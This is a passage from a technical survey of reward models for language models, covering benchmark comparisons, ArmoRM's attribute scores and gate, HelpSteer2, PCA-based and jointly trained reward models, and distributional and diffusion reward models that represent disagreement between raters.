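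| Ties | 102 | Several equally correct answers | 81.2 |
| Average | | | 84.1 |

The Ties domain also tests the gaps between scores. One of its questions asks for a color of the rainbow. Suppose "red" scores 3, "green" scores 2 and a wrong answer scores 1.5. Both correct answers outscore the wrong one, but the gap between them is larger than the gap between "green" and the wrong answer. Reinforcement learning on these scores would reward a policy more for switching from "green" to "red" than for switching from the wrong answer to "green". Ties gives credit both for ranking correct answers above wrong ones and for scoring correct answers closer to each other than to wrong ones.

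PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One measures agreement with human votes, and the other tests whether a reward model can find correct answers to questions with known solutions. JudgeBench also tests correctness, using pairs of responses in which one is right and the other wrong. Wang and colleagues compiled these results in September 2026:

| Model | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
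|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge | 64.7 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 64.8 |

The first three are scalar reward models. The best of them has about a ninth as many parameters as the Nemotron model and beats it on every test. The older Skywork model is about the same size as the new one but scores 6 to 14 points lower, so size can't explain the improvement. Before the newest Skywork models, scalar reward models picked the correct answer only a little more often than chance on PPE and JudgeBench. Like RUBER, they could give a high score to a fluent reply that was wrong.

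Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so it is a poor guide to how current LLM judges compare. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested more recent judges on HelpSteer. The responses that Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected had an average rating of 3.23, and those that Claude Haiku 5.5 selected averaged 3.26. The averages for the six small reward models ranged from 3.20 to 3.33. A small scalar model can evidently still match a much more capable judge at picking out helpful responses to ordinary prompts.

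A reward model's benchmark score best predicts its performance on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to problems from seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

Accuracy on the benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Lambert, who helped create the benchmark, calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy." Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests, against 17 reward models. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60. Some with higher scores did worse because they had started from a different language model than the policy or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues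 therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the top model itself.

Accuracy within prompts is also a poor guide to filtering performance. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared nine evaluators, the one with the highest accuracy on the original RewardBench selected responses rated 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best selection.

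## ArmoRM and its successors: scoring several attributes, then combining them

A high score from a scalar reward model doesn't show whether the answer scored well because it was helpful or merely because it was long. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used in place of human judgment in their experiment, predicts separate ratings for 19 attributes and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) wanted developers to be able to notice, for example, that 60% of a score came from length, and then change the weights.

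### One encoder, 19 attribute scores and a gate

ArmoRM takes its encoder from FsfairX, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the encoder and replaced the score head with a linear layer that has one output per attribute:

rᵢ = wᵢ · h

Training minimizes the squared error between each output and a rating scaled to between 0 and 1. Of the 19 attributes, five come from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback, five from a collection of rated code, and one, safety, from BeaverTails. The other three are overall grades from further collections. No response has all 19 ratings, so training skips the missing ones. Helpfulness appears twice because people rated it in HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated it in UltraFeedback, following different instructions.

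A second small network, the gate, sets the weights. It reads the encoder's vector for the prompt, without the response, and returns 19 weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Most attribute scores rise with verbosity, and the gate has no negative weights to cancel this. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute before adding them up:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

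total = Σᵢ gᵢ r′ᵢ

Here gᵢ is the weight from the gate, and λᵢ is just large enough to remove the attribute's rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

The gate learns from about a million pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Totals built from ratings between 0 and 1 differ too little for this loss, since a difference of 0.02 gives a preference probability of only 0.505. Training therefore multiplies the totals by a learned factor that starts at 100, which initially raises that probability to 0.88.

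ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX. It gained most on reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8), but scored slightly lower on ordinary chat. These results don't show how much the gate contributed, because the paper reports no version with fixed weights and no plain score head trained on the same comparisons.

### The same scores, two totals

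To see what the gate does, take three attributes and two responses. The numbers are invented, and the scores already include the verbosity correction:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Response B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| Weights for a safety question | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | A: 0.40, B: 0.77 |
| Weights for a coding question | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | A: 0.79, B: 0.53 |

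B wins on the safety question and A on the coding question, although their attribute scores are the same for both questions. A developer can also see how much each attribute contributed. On the coding question, A's lead of 0.26 consists of 0.25 from helpfulness and 0.08 from correctness, minus 0.07 for safety.

ArmoRM provides attribute scores and weights that change with the prompt, both of which a scalar model hides. A program that uses only the total loses this information. Suppose a third response to the coding question scores 1.0 for helpfulness, 0.5 for correctness and 0.9 for safety. Its total is also 0.79, so best-of-n or reinforcement learning will treat it the same as A, even though it is much less correct.

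For any one prompt, ArmoRM is again a scalar score head, because the weights are fixed and the total reduces to w(x) · h, where w(x) is a weighted sum of the attribute directions. The vector h has 4,096 entries. The attribute scores preserve at most 19 directions in that space, and the total preserves one.

The gate's weights also don't depend on the response. If someone asks a harmless coding question and the answer contains dangerous code, the safety weight stays at 0.1. A drop in safety from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the overall score by 0.08, and a 0.16 increase in helpfulness offsets that.

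### What a visible weight means

The weights are easy to inspect, but what they mean is not always clear. The model's online documentation, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, gives an example where the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful." Code complexity has the largest weight, at 0.199, followed by verbosity at −0.109 (negative because of the correction) and instruction-following at 0.079.

The gate can put weight on code complexity for a question about synonyms, even though the two have no obvious connection. It is trained only to predict which response wins, not to choose sensible weights. The code complexity output was also trained only on coding examples, because other examples had no rating for it and training skipped missing ratings. On a vocabulary question, that output probably measures something else that helps predict the winner.

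Even a sensible weight explains only part of a decision. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models with a gate and 20 unnamed score heads learned from comparisons. Earlier researchers tried to find out what a head does by looking at the prompts where it has the most weight. Wang, Mu and colleagues instead chose examples by multiplying the weight by the difference between the head's scores for the two responses, as in the breakdown of A's lead above. On Reddit data, the head and the whole model scored the same response higher in 93% of the examples chosen this way, compared with 78% of those chosen by weight alone.

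That comparison favors the new measure, since a head that contributes a lot to the total will tend to agree with that total. A stricter test is to remove the head and see whether the model's choice changes. The choice changed in about 8% of cases with either measure, so even without the head that seems most important, the others usually lead to the same choice.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, finds the layer at which the score gap between two responses reaches half its final size. This layer is about 90% of the way through a scalar Skywork model. In ArmoRM it comes earlier and varies much more from pair to pair. The paper explains the difference by ArmoRM's attributes and gate, which is plausible, but the two models also have different encoders. A comparison with FsfairX, which shares ArmoRM's encoder, would have been more informative.

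### Where the attribute ratings come from

ArmoRM's human ratings of general quality come from the first HelpSteer, with one rater per response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a more careful successor. About 1,000 people rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts on five attributes, from 0 to 4. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. The team then kept the three raters who agreed most. This table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness and the final agreement between raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa:

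| Attribute | Correlation in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness is suspiciously high. If we treat the kappa of 0.79 as a correlation, the average helpfulness ratings from two separate panels of three raters would correlate at only about 0.92. The same people rated both attributes, so the two ratings probably share errors, as in the halo effect. Complexity and verbosity are nearly independent of helpfulness, so these are the attributes a single helpfulness rating would lose.

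Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to predict all five attributes but then combined only three of them, with fixed weights:

total = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

These weights were chosen because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, where the model's reported accuracy is 88.8%. If the same weights were used to get that figure, it slightly overstates the model's accuracy.

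They also tested whether it helps to avoid combining the attributes into a weighted total. In SteerLM 2.0, the policy learns to write responses with requested attribute values, and the team then requests 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. This policy scored 8.28 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.13 for a policy trained on the weighted total with PPO. It did worse on AlpacaEval, which consists mostly of simple requests (29.9 against 33.2). The MT-Bench result is weaker evidence because the team used that test to choose which version of each model to keep.

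PPO training on the total lowered the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of choosing true answers, from 60.3 to 56.3, even though correctness had the largest weight. Wang, Dong and colleagues suspect this happened because their prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions.

### Preference directions from plain comparisons

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, do without attribute ratings. Their decomposed reward models start from 550,000 ordinary comparisons and work as follows:

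1. A frozen encoder turns both responses in each comparison into vectors, and the method subtracts one from the other: z = h_chosen − h_rejected.
2. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the next one perpendicular to it, and so on.
3. Each direction w becomes a score head, s = w · h. The method keeps the first 100.
4. A new user, or a test of a particular quality, supplies 5 to 15 comparisons. Each head gets a weight proportional to e^(−loss), where the loss is its average Bradley–Terry loss on those comparisons.

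One test was RPR, which covers five specific qualities, including humor and scientific rigor. The other was RewardBench. Luo and colleagues also tried 100 random directions with the same weighting step, in two versions, and the table gives the better one:

| Accuracy | RPR, Gemma-2B | RewardBench, Gemma-2B | RPR, Llama-3-8B | RewardBench, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained score head | 71.4% | 73.3% | 84.4% | 87.1% |
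| 100 random directions | 84.8% | 78.7% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 100 principal directions | 90.0% | 81.4% | 93.1% | 88.5% |

The principal directions always did better than random ones, but with Gemma-2B, random directions accounted for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained on RPR. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the few comparisons that show which quality is being tested, which the single trained head is not given.

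The paper's theoretical argument for using principal components doesn't work. Luo and colleagues shift the differences z so that their average is zero, and then argue that Bradley–Terry training leads to a solution of

Σw = (2λ/c) w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, λ is a positive penalty on large weights, and c comes from approximating 1 − σ(t) as ½ + ct, with σ for the sigmoid. But c is −¼, so the equation would require a negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix can't have. The only solution is w = 0. This makes sense, because after the shift the chosen responses no longer differ from the rejected ones on average in any direction. The case for the method therefore rests on its experimental results.

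### A single score and attribute scores on one encoder

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine the two kinds of training. Their model SMORM, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, has one score head for comparisons and another for attributes. Both heads and the encoder train together on the sum of two losses:

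loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) + Σᵢ (rᵢ − ratingᵢ)²

The comparisons and the ratings can come from different datasets. This matters because comparisons are far easier to collect.

Zhang and colleagues connect the losses through the size of the errors. The sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so if the gap between two scores is off by some amount, the preference probability is off by at most a quarter of that amount. This leads to the bound

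average error in preference probability ≤ ¼ √(2 · mean squared error)

If scores are typically off by 0.2, the mean squared error is 0.04 and the probability is off by at most 0.07 on average. The factor of 2 inside the root assumes that the errors on the two responses don't tend to go in opposite directions. Without that assumption, the factor should be 4.

The bound also works in only one direction, since accurate preferences don't determine the level of the scores. Zhang and colleagues use another theorem to argue that joint training helps. With enough data, both heads should have smaller errors than if trained alone, because both sets of labels help fit the same encoder.

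The experiments mostly support this. With Mistral-7B as the encoder, a model trained on 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings reached 79.9 on RewardBench using the average of its attribute scores, compared with 66.0 for one trained on the ratings alone. In a smaller test, the team derived the comparisons from the attribute ratings, so joint training added no new labels. RewardBench accuracy still rose from 51.3 to 56.8, though guessing would give 50.

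The paper's most prominent result is that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 88.8 for the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. The gap equals about six of the benchmark's 2,985 comparisons, so the smaller model matched the larger one rather than beating it. That is still impressive for a model a tenth of the size, but the 7B model also had the 40,000 extra comparisons and a gate like ArmoRM's. With the same encoder and data, a plain average of the attributes scored only 79.9, so the gate seems to add about nine points. An equal average is a poor way to compute a total, though, since it gives 40% of the weight to complexity and verbosity.

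Training on attribute ratings also helped when only SMORM's single score was used, evidently by improving the encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against this score and measured true quality with a separate reward model. Quality kept rising, whereas with an ordinary scalar reward model it eventually fell in some of the tests. The single score alone worked about as well as its average with the attribute scores.

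### What a scalar model's vector already holds

ArmoRM shows that a scalar model's vector can contain much more information than its score. ArmoRM uses FsfairX's encoder unchanged, so the improvement from 83.6 to 89.0 came from information that FsfairX had computed but its score head had dropped. New data trained the attribute layer and the gate to extract this information, but didn't change the vectors.

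Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested this for many reward models with a benchmark called MRMBench. They freeze each model and train a small classifier to predict a label from its vector, such as "harmful" or "harmless." The benchmark covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes, with two labels per attribute in the easy version and three in the hard one. They conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, though none does well on all six dimensions. These are the easy-version accuracies of three models, including the one with the highest average, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B:

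| Accuracy (%) | RM-Gemma-2B | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 90.9 | 83.2 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 71.1 | 66.0 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 72.6 | 69.8 |
| Coherence | 72.5 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.5 |
| Average | 74.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |

The classifier in the first column seems to give every response the same label. RM-Gemma-2B's accuracy on harmlessness is 54.5% in the easy version and 45.5% in the hard one. These add up to 100%, as they would if the classifier called everything harmful in one version and harmless in the other. Its accuracy on helpfulness is 71.7% in both, which fits a classifier that calls everything helpful.

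If so, the best model clearly beats a constant answer only on harmlessness. The other five attributes may well be present in the vectors, since a classifier can carry information and still be less accurate than a constant answer when one label is much more common. But these accuracies don't show that they are, so the conclusion about capturing preferences is too strong.

Wang, Huo and colleagues also found that MRMBench accuracy correlated above 0.8 on every dimension with the results of training a policy. The ten reward models in that test differed mainly in how much training data they had, and more data probably improves both the accuracy and the policy results.

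A more direct test used the vector during training. The team discarded a response whenever its vector was far from every label's typical vector, on the theory that its score was unreliable. The policy's win rate against its starting point rose from 57% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number of responses at random lowered it to 54%. This is a single run with GPT-4 as the judge, but it suggests an easy way to use information that the score leaves out.

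### What the attributes cost

Good attribute ratings are expensive. HelpSteer2 kept roughly 64,000 completed rating forms and excluded about as many. This effort improved the results, since the same 70-billion-parameter model scored only 66.1 on RewardBench after training on the first HelpSteer, although the stronger responses in HelpSteer2 must account for part of the difference. ArmoRM saves money by taking at least 240,000 of its 585,000 rated examples from GPT-4, but it then learns to reproduce GPT-4's judgments of honesty or helpfulness. SMORM's 8-billion-parameter version used only 20,000 rated responses and scored 90.4, about the same as ArmoRM.

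Someone also has to choose the attributes before rating starts. ArmoRM's 19 attributes don't include humor, so a developer can't get funny answers by changing the weights. Principal directions avoid this problem, and one picked the funnier response 96% of the time with Gemma-2B, compared with 69% for the trained score head. But the directions have no names, and Luo and colleagues did not examine what each one measures. The direction that picked the funnier responses was also among the best for user-friendliness.

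Any set of weights, whether learned or set by hand, is a judgment about what matters. ArmoRM's gate learns one compromise from ten pooled collections of comparisons, although raters weight qualities differently, as USR's raters did. A developer can override the gate, but then has to decide how much correctness to give up for a point of safety. Luo and colleagues' method can fit the weights to one person from five comparisons, though the results were unstable with only three.

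## Scores as distributions: keeping the disagreement between raters

Suppose four people rate two responses from 0 to 4. The first response gets 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the second gets 0, 0, 4 and 4. Both average 2, so training with squared error pushes the predicted scores for both toward 2. But all four raters find the first response mediocre, while two find the second excellent and two find it useless.

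HelpSteer2, as first published, contained only combined ratings and left out the examples on which raters disagreed most. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual ratings, three to five per response, and restored the omitted examples. Wang and colleagues, who later tested their diffusion reward model on this data, counted how often the raters disagreed. For helpfulness, the ratings of 43.49% of responses span at least two points, and 24.34% of responses have both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness are almost the same (41.99% and 24.24%), which is surprising for an attribute that often has a right answer.

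Some of this spread would appear even if opinion were not divided. Suppose each rater independently gives a response a 1 with a probability of 25%, a 2 with 50% and a 3 with 25%. Three such ratings span two points 28% of the time, and 9% of the time they include a 1 and a 3 but no 2. In the real data, 28.20% of responses have ratings in separate clusters, which is too many for random variation of this size to explain. But a wide range of ratings doesn't prove that people fall into two camps.

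### Where the disagreement comes from

Zhang and colleagues read samples of response pairs on which raters disagreed and classified the causes, allowing several per pair. In HelpSteer2, 44% of the disagreements involved the length of the response, 32% its format, 24% errors, 22% an ambiguous request and 22% aesthetic taste. In MultiPref, four people compare the same two responses. In a typical disagreement there, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer has 356 words and the other 53. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6). Still, most of the disagreements were about preferences that a reasonable person could hold.

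Raters also disagree with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Different raters also use the rating scale differently, as Lowe noted about ADEM. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for individual raters, points out that pooling their judgments fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual rater.

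To tell lasting disagreement from inconsistency, researchers have to ask the same person more than once. Suppose the votes on responses A and B split evenly. Perhaps half of the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, or perhaps nobody cares and everyone picks at random. One vote from each person looks the same in both cases. If everyone votes twice, each rater's two votes always match in the first case and match half the time in the second. More generally, let pᵢ be rater i's own probability of choosing A, and code a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. If a rater's two votes are independent given pᵢ, then

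Cov(first vote, second vote) = Var(pᵢ)

This is 0.25 for the two camps and 0 for the indifferent raters.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous single votes determine the average preference but not how much of the disagreement is lasting. Measuring lasting disagreement takes repeated votes by the same person, and letting people abstain shows how many have no real preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) has a similar result for training. No method that chooses a model by minimizing a loss over the data, as most practical methods do, can reliably estimate the variance of preferences from anonymous comparisons, but pairs of judgments by the same person are enough. This information is therefore lost when the labels are collected. The repeated ratings in HelpSteer2 come from different people, so they show the total spread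 but not its causes.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

When raters disagree, a scalar reward model combines their preferences into a single score for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if people compare all pairs of responses equally often, scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss rank the responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the others.

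The reason is simple. At the minimum of the loss, the predicted wins of each response a match its actual wins:

Σ_b σ(s_a − s_b) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

where σ is the sigmoid. The left side increases with s_a, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. (The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues also covers a small penalty on large scores.)

A Borda count can rank responses differently from their average utility, meaning how much people value them on average. Suppose 60% of raters favor A by 3 points and 40% favor B by 10, and each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Then

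P(A wins) = 0.6 · σ(3) + 0.4 · σ(−10) ≈ 0.57

average utility of A − average utility of B = 0.6 · 3 − 0.4 · 10 = −2.2

A wins about 57% of the comparisons and gets a score 0.29 higher than B's, although B is better by 2.2 points on average. If the second group favored B by only 4 points, A's win rate would barely change, rising to 58%, but A would now be better on average, by 0.2 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

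Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. A reward model trained on these users' comparisons gives lower scores to answers that mention the grant. This saves most users a little time but does serious harm to the low-income students who need the information.

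The Borda count also depends on which other responses people see. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40, but A's average win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.7, because everyone prefers B to C. B therefore gets the highest score, but removing C would put A first.

Average utility isn't always the better target, because giving the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Collecting ratings isn't a complete solution either. Minimizing squared error recovers the average rating, but on a scale from 0 to 4 nobody can favor B by more than 4 points, so in the example above the average rating would favor A, just as the votes do. The Borda count and average utility give the same order when raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution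 for every response.

### From one score to a mean and a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version of their method, distributional preference learning, the evaluator returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A wins) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, A wins 59%. The other version divides the scale into evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each, so the distribution can have several peaks.

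They tested both on HH-RLHF, a public collection from Anthropic. For half of its comparisons, people chose the more helpful response, and for the other half the less harmful one. The evaluator doesn't see which instruction applied. One test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often the evaluator scored a harmful answer above a safe one:

| Evaluator | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
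|---|---|---|
| Scalar, helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Scalar, harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar, all comparisons | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

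The low quantile is the score that a response exceeds 99% of the time. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution, so its low quantile is poor. Compared with the scalar model, the best version cut the rate of mistakes almost in half but lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. The predicted distributions also revealed the mixture of instructions. In the first version, differences between the mean scores accounted for 89% of the total variance after training on helpfulness alone and 77% after training on harmlessness alone, but only 53% after training on both. The method clearly worked here, though disagreement between two opposing instructions is much simpler than disagreement among many people with different tastes.

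Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on disagreements between people. They measured how well evaluators recognize response pairs that strongly divide raters, using AUROC, the probability that a divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a pair on which raters agree. Guessing gives 0.5. A scalar model has no disagreement score, so they treated a small gap between its two scores as a sign of disagreement:

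| Evaluator | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority choice | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every rater's choice | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, from choices alone | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, from strength of preference | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of the five ratings | | 0.648 |

The scalar models did no better than guessing at identifying the pairs that divided raters, even after training on every rater's choice. A small gap between two scores can mean that raters disagree, but it can just as easily mean that they all find the two responses alike. LLM judges have the same problem. One picked a winner for 76.0% of the strongly divided pairs in MultiPref and for 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed.

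The models that predict distributions did better, but 0.65 is still far from reliable. The last two models in the table were about as accurate as the scalar ones at predicting which response people preferred. The model that learned a mean and a spread from choices alone was much less accurate, at 53% on MultiPref compared with 66% for Bradley–Terry.

### Why choices alone don't fix a mean and a spread

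Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why comparisons alone don't determine the means and spreads of the scores. The probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the means divided by the combined spread. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give 76%, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. The zero point is also arbitrary, as with Bradley–Terry scores. A single pair also can't show which response divides raters more, because standard deviations of 1 and 1 give the same combined spread as 1.41 and 0.

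Using the strength of each preference gives the scale a unit, but not a zero point. In the table above, the second mean-and-spread model treats a difference of less than 0.5 points as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one.

Fang and colleagues fix both with two coarse labels for each response, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding them, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

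s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

With thresholds of 1 and 3, if 84% of raters score a response above 1 and 16% score it above 3, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation rises to 2. Labels as coarse as "bad," "normal" and "good" are therefore enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation, provided that the scores follow a normal distribution.

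They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref with anchors from three automatic sources. Its RewardBench accuracy was between 78.4% and 82.1%, compared with 73.2% for the same model without anchors and 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. In reinforcement learning, the version without anchors soon lowered the policy's quality, as measured by a separate reward model, while the anchored versions did not.

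These results are weaker evidence about disagreement because the anchors came from a Skywork reward model or DeepSeek-V4 judges, not from people. Each response got one score, which was converted to labels using two thresholds. If a score depends only on the text, repeating it gives the same labels, so the anchors by themselves favor a spread of zero. They also add knowledge from much stronger evaluators that the comparison models lack, which could account for most of the gain on RewardBench. On human votes from PPE, one of the anchored models trained on MultiPref reached 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

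The missing scale also matters less for choosing a response than for interpreting its spread. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten doesn't change which response has the best low quantile, but you need the scale to know whether a standard deviation of 2 means strong disagreement.

### The diffusion reward model

A mean and a standard deviation describe a bell curve. For the response rated 0, 0, 4 and 4, the curve peaks at 2, a rating nobody gave. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues published a reward model that can represent two separate peaks. Like ArmoRM, it keeps FsfairX's encoder frozen, but its score head is a diffusion network, the kind used to generate images by gradually removing noise. The head has about 12 million parameters, compared with 7.5 billion in the encoder, and took about one GPU-hour to train once the encoder had computed the vectors.

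For training, Wang and colleagues add random noise ε to a vector of ratings r₀:

noisy ratings = √a · r₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where a smaller a means more noise. The head receives the noisy ratings, the noise level and the encoder's vector h, and learns to predict ε by minimizing squared error. This doesn't average 0 and 4 into 2, because the head also sees where the noisy rating lies. To simplify, suppose half of the raters gave a response 0, the other half gave it 4, and adding noise produced a 3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the 3 is weak evidence and the best guess at the original rating is 2.25. If the standard deviation is 1, the best guess is 3.93.

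To score a response, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which gives one sample of the ratings. It does this from 32 random starting points. For the divisive response, an ideal model would end near 0 about half the time and near 4 the other half.

The model was trained on ArmoRM's training data, where a response usually has only one rating for each attribute, so it has to estimate disagreement from the different ratings given to similar responses. The spread of its predicted scores therefore reflects both real disagreement between people and differences in the text that the encoder fails to capture.

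Wang and colleagues compared the samples with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. They used several measures of distance, including the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. A prediction of exactly 2 has a distance of 0 from the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and a distance of 2 from 0, 0, 4, 4. The L1 distance adds up the differences in the share of each rating and ignores how far apart the ratings are. Lower is better for both:

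| Prediction | Helpfulness, Wasserstein | Helpfulness, L1 | Correctness, Wasserstein | Correctness, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion reward model | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 1.006 |
| Same distribution for every response | 1.030 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.994 |
| One rating for each response | 1.032 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 1.386 |

The model was the most accurate on helpfulness. On correctness, predicting the same overall distribution of ratings for every response was slightly better than the model by L1 distance, and also better by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.224 against 0.251).

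A Wasserstein distance of 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 4 may be partly due to the small number of human ratings. Suppose people are split evenly between 0 and 4 on some response, and an evaluator predicts that split exactly. With only four raters, the ratings will often split three to one or four to none, and the average Wasserstein distance from the prediction will be 0.75. A correct prediction has a lower average distance on responses where people agree more.

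The comparison also lacks a strong simple baseline, such as an ordinary score with a suitable fixed spread around it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying, found that correcting an ordinary model's overconfidence recovered most of the label distribution without training on it. The task is different, but part of the diffusion model's advantage may also come from having any reasonable spread.

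The shape of the output is only a weak sign of disagreement between raters. The samples had several separate peaks for 55.5% of the responses whose helpfulness ratings spanned at least two points, 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings, and 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. Ratings spanned at least two points for 43.49% of all responses, and for about 53% of those whose samples had several peaks.

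### What the distribution is good for

The most useful result concerns abstaining. For a pair of responses, Wang and colleagues estimate p, the probability that a sample for the first response is higher than a sample for the second. The uncertainty is 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 0 if one response always wins and 1 if each wins half the time. On RMB, a benchmark for helpfulness and harmlessness, they discarded the most uncertain 30% of cases. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points:

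| RMB test | All cases | Most certain 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, pairs | 80.80% | 88.11% |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 73.97% | 78.52% |
| Helpfulness, best of several | 65.67% | 72.15% |
| Harmlessness, best of several | 61.24% | 68.23% |

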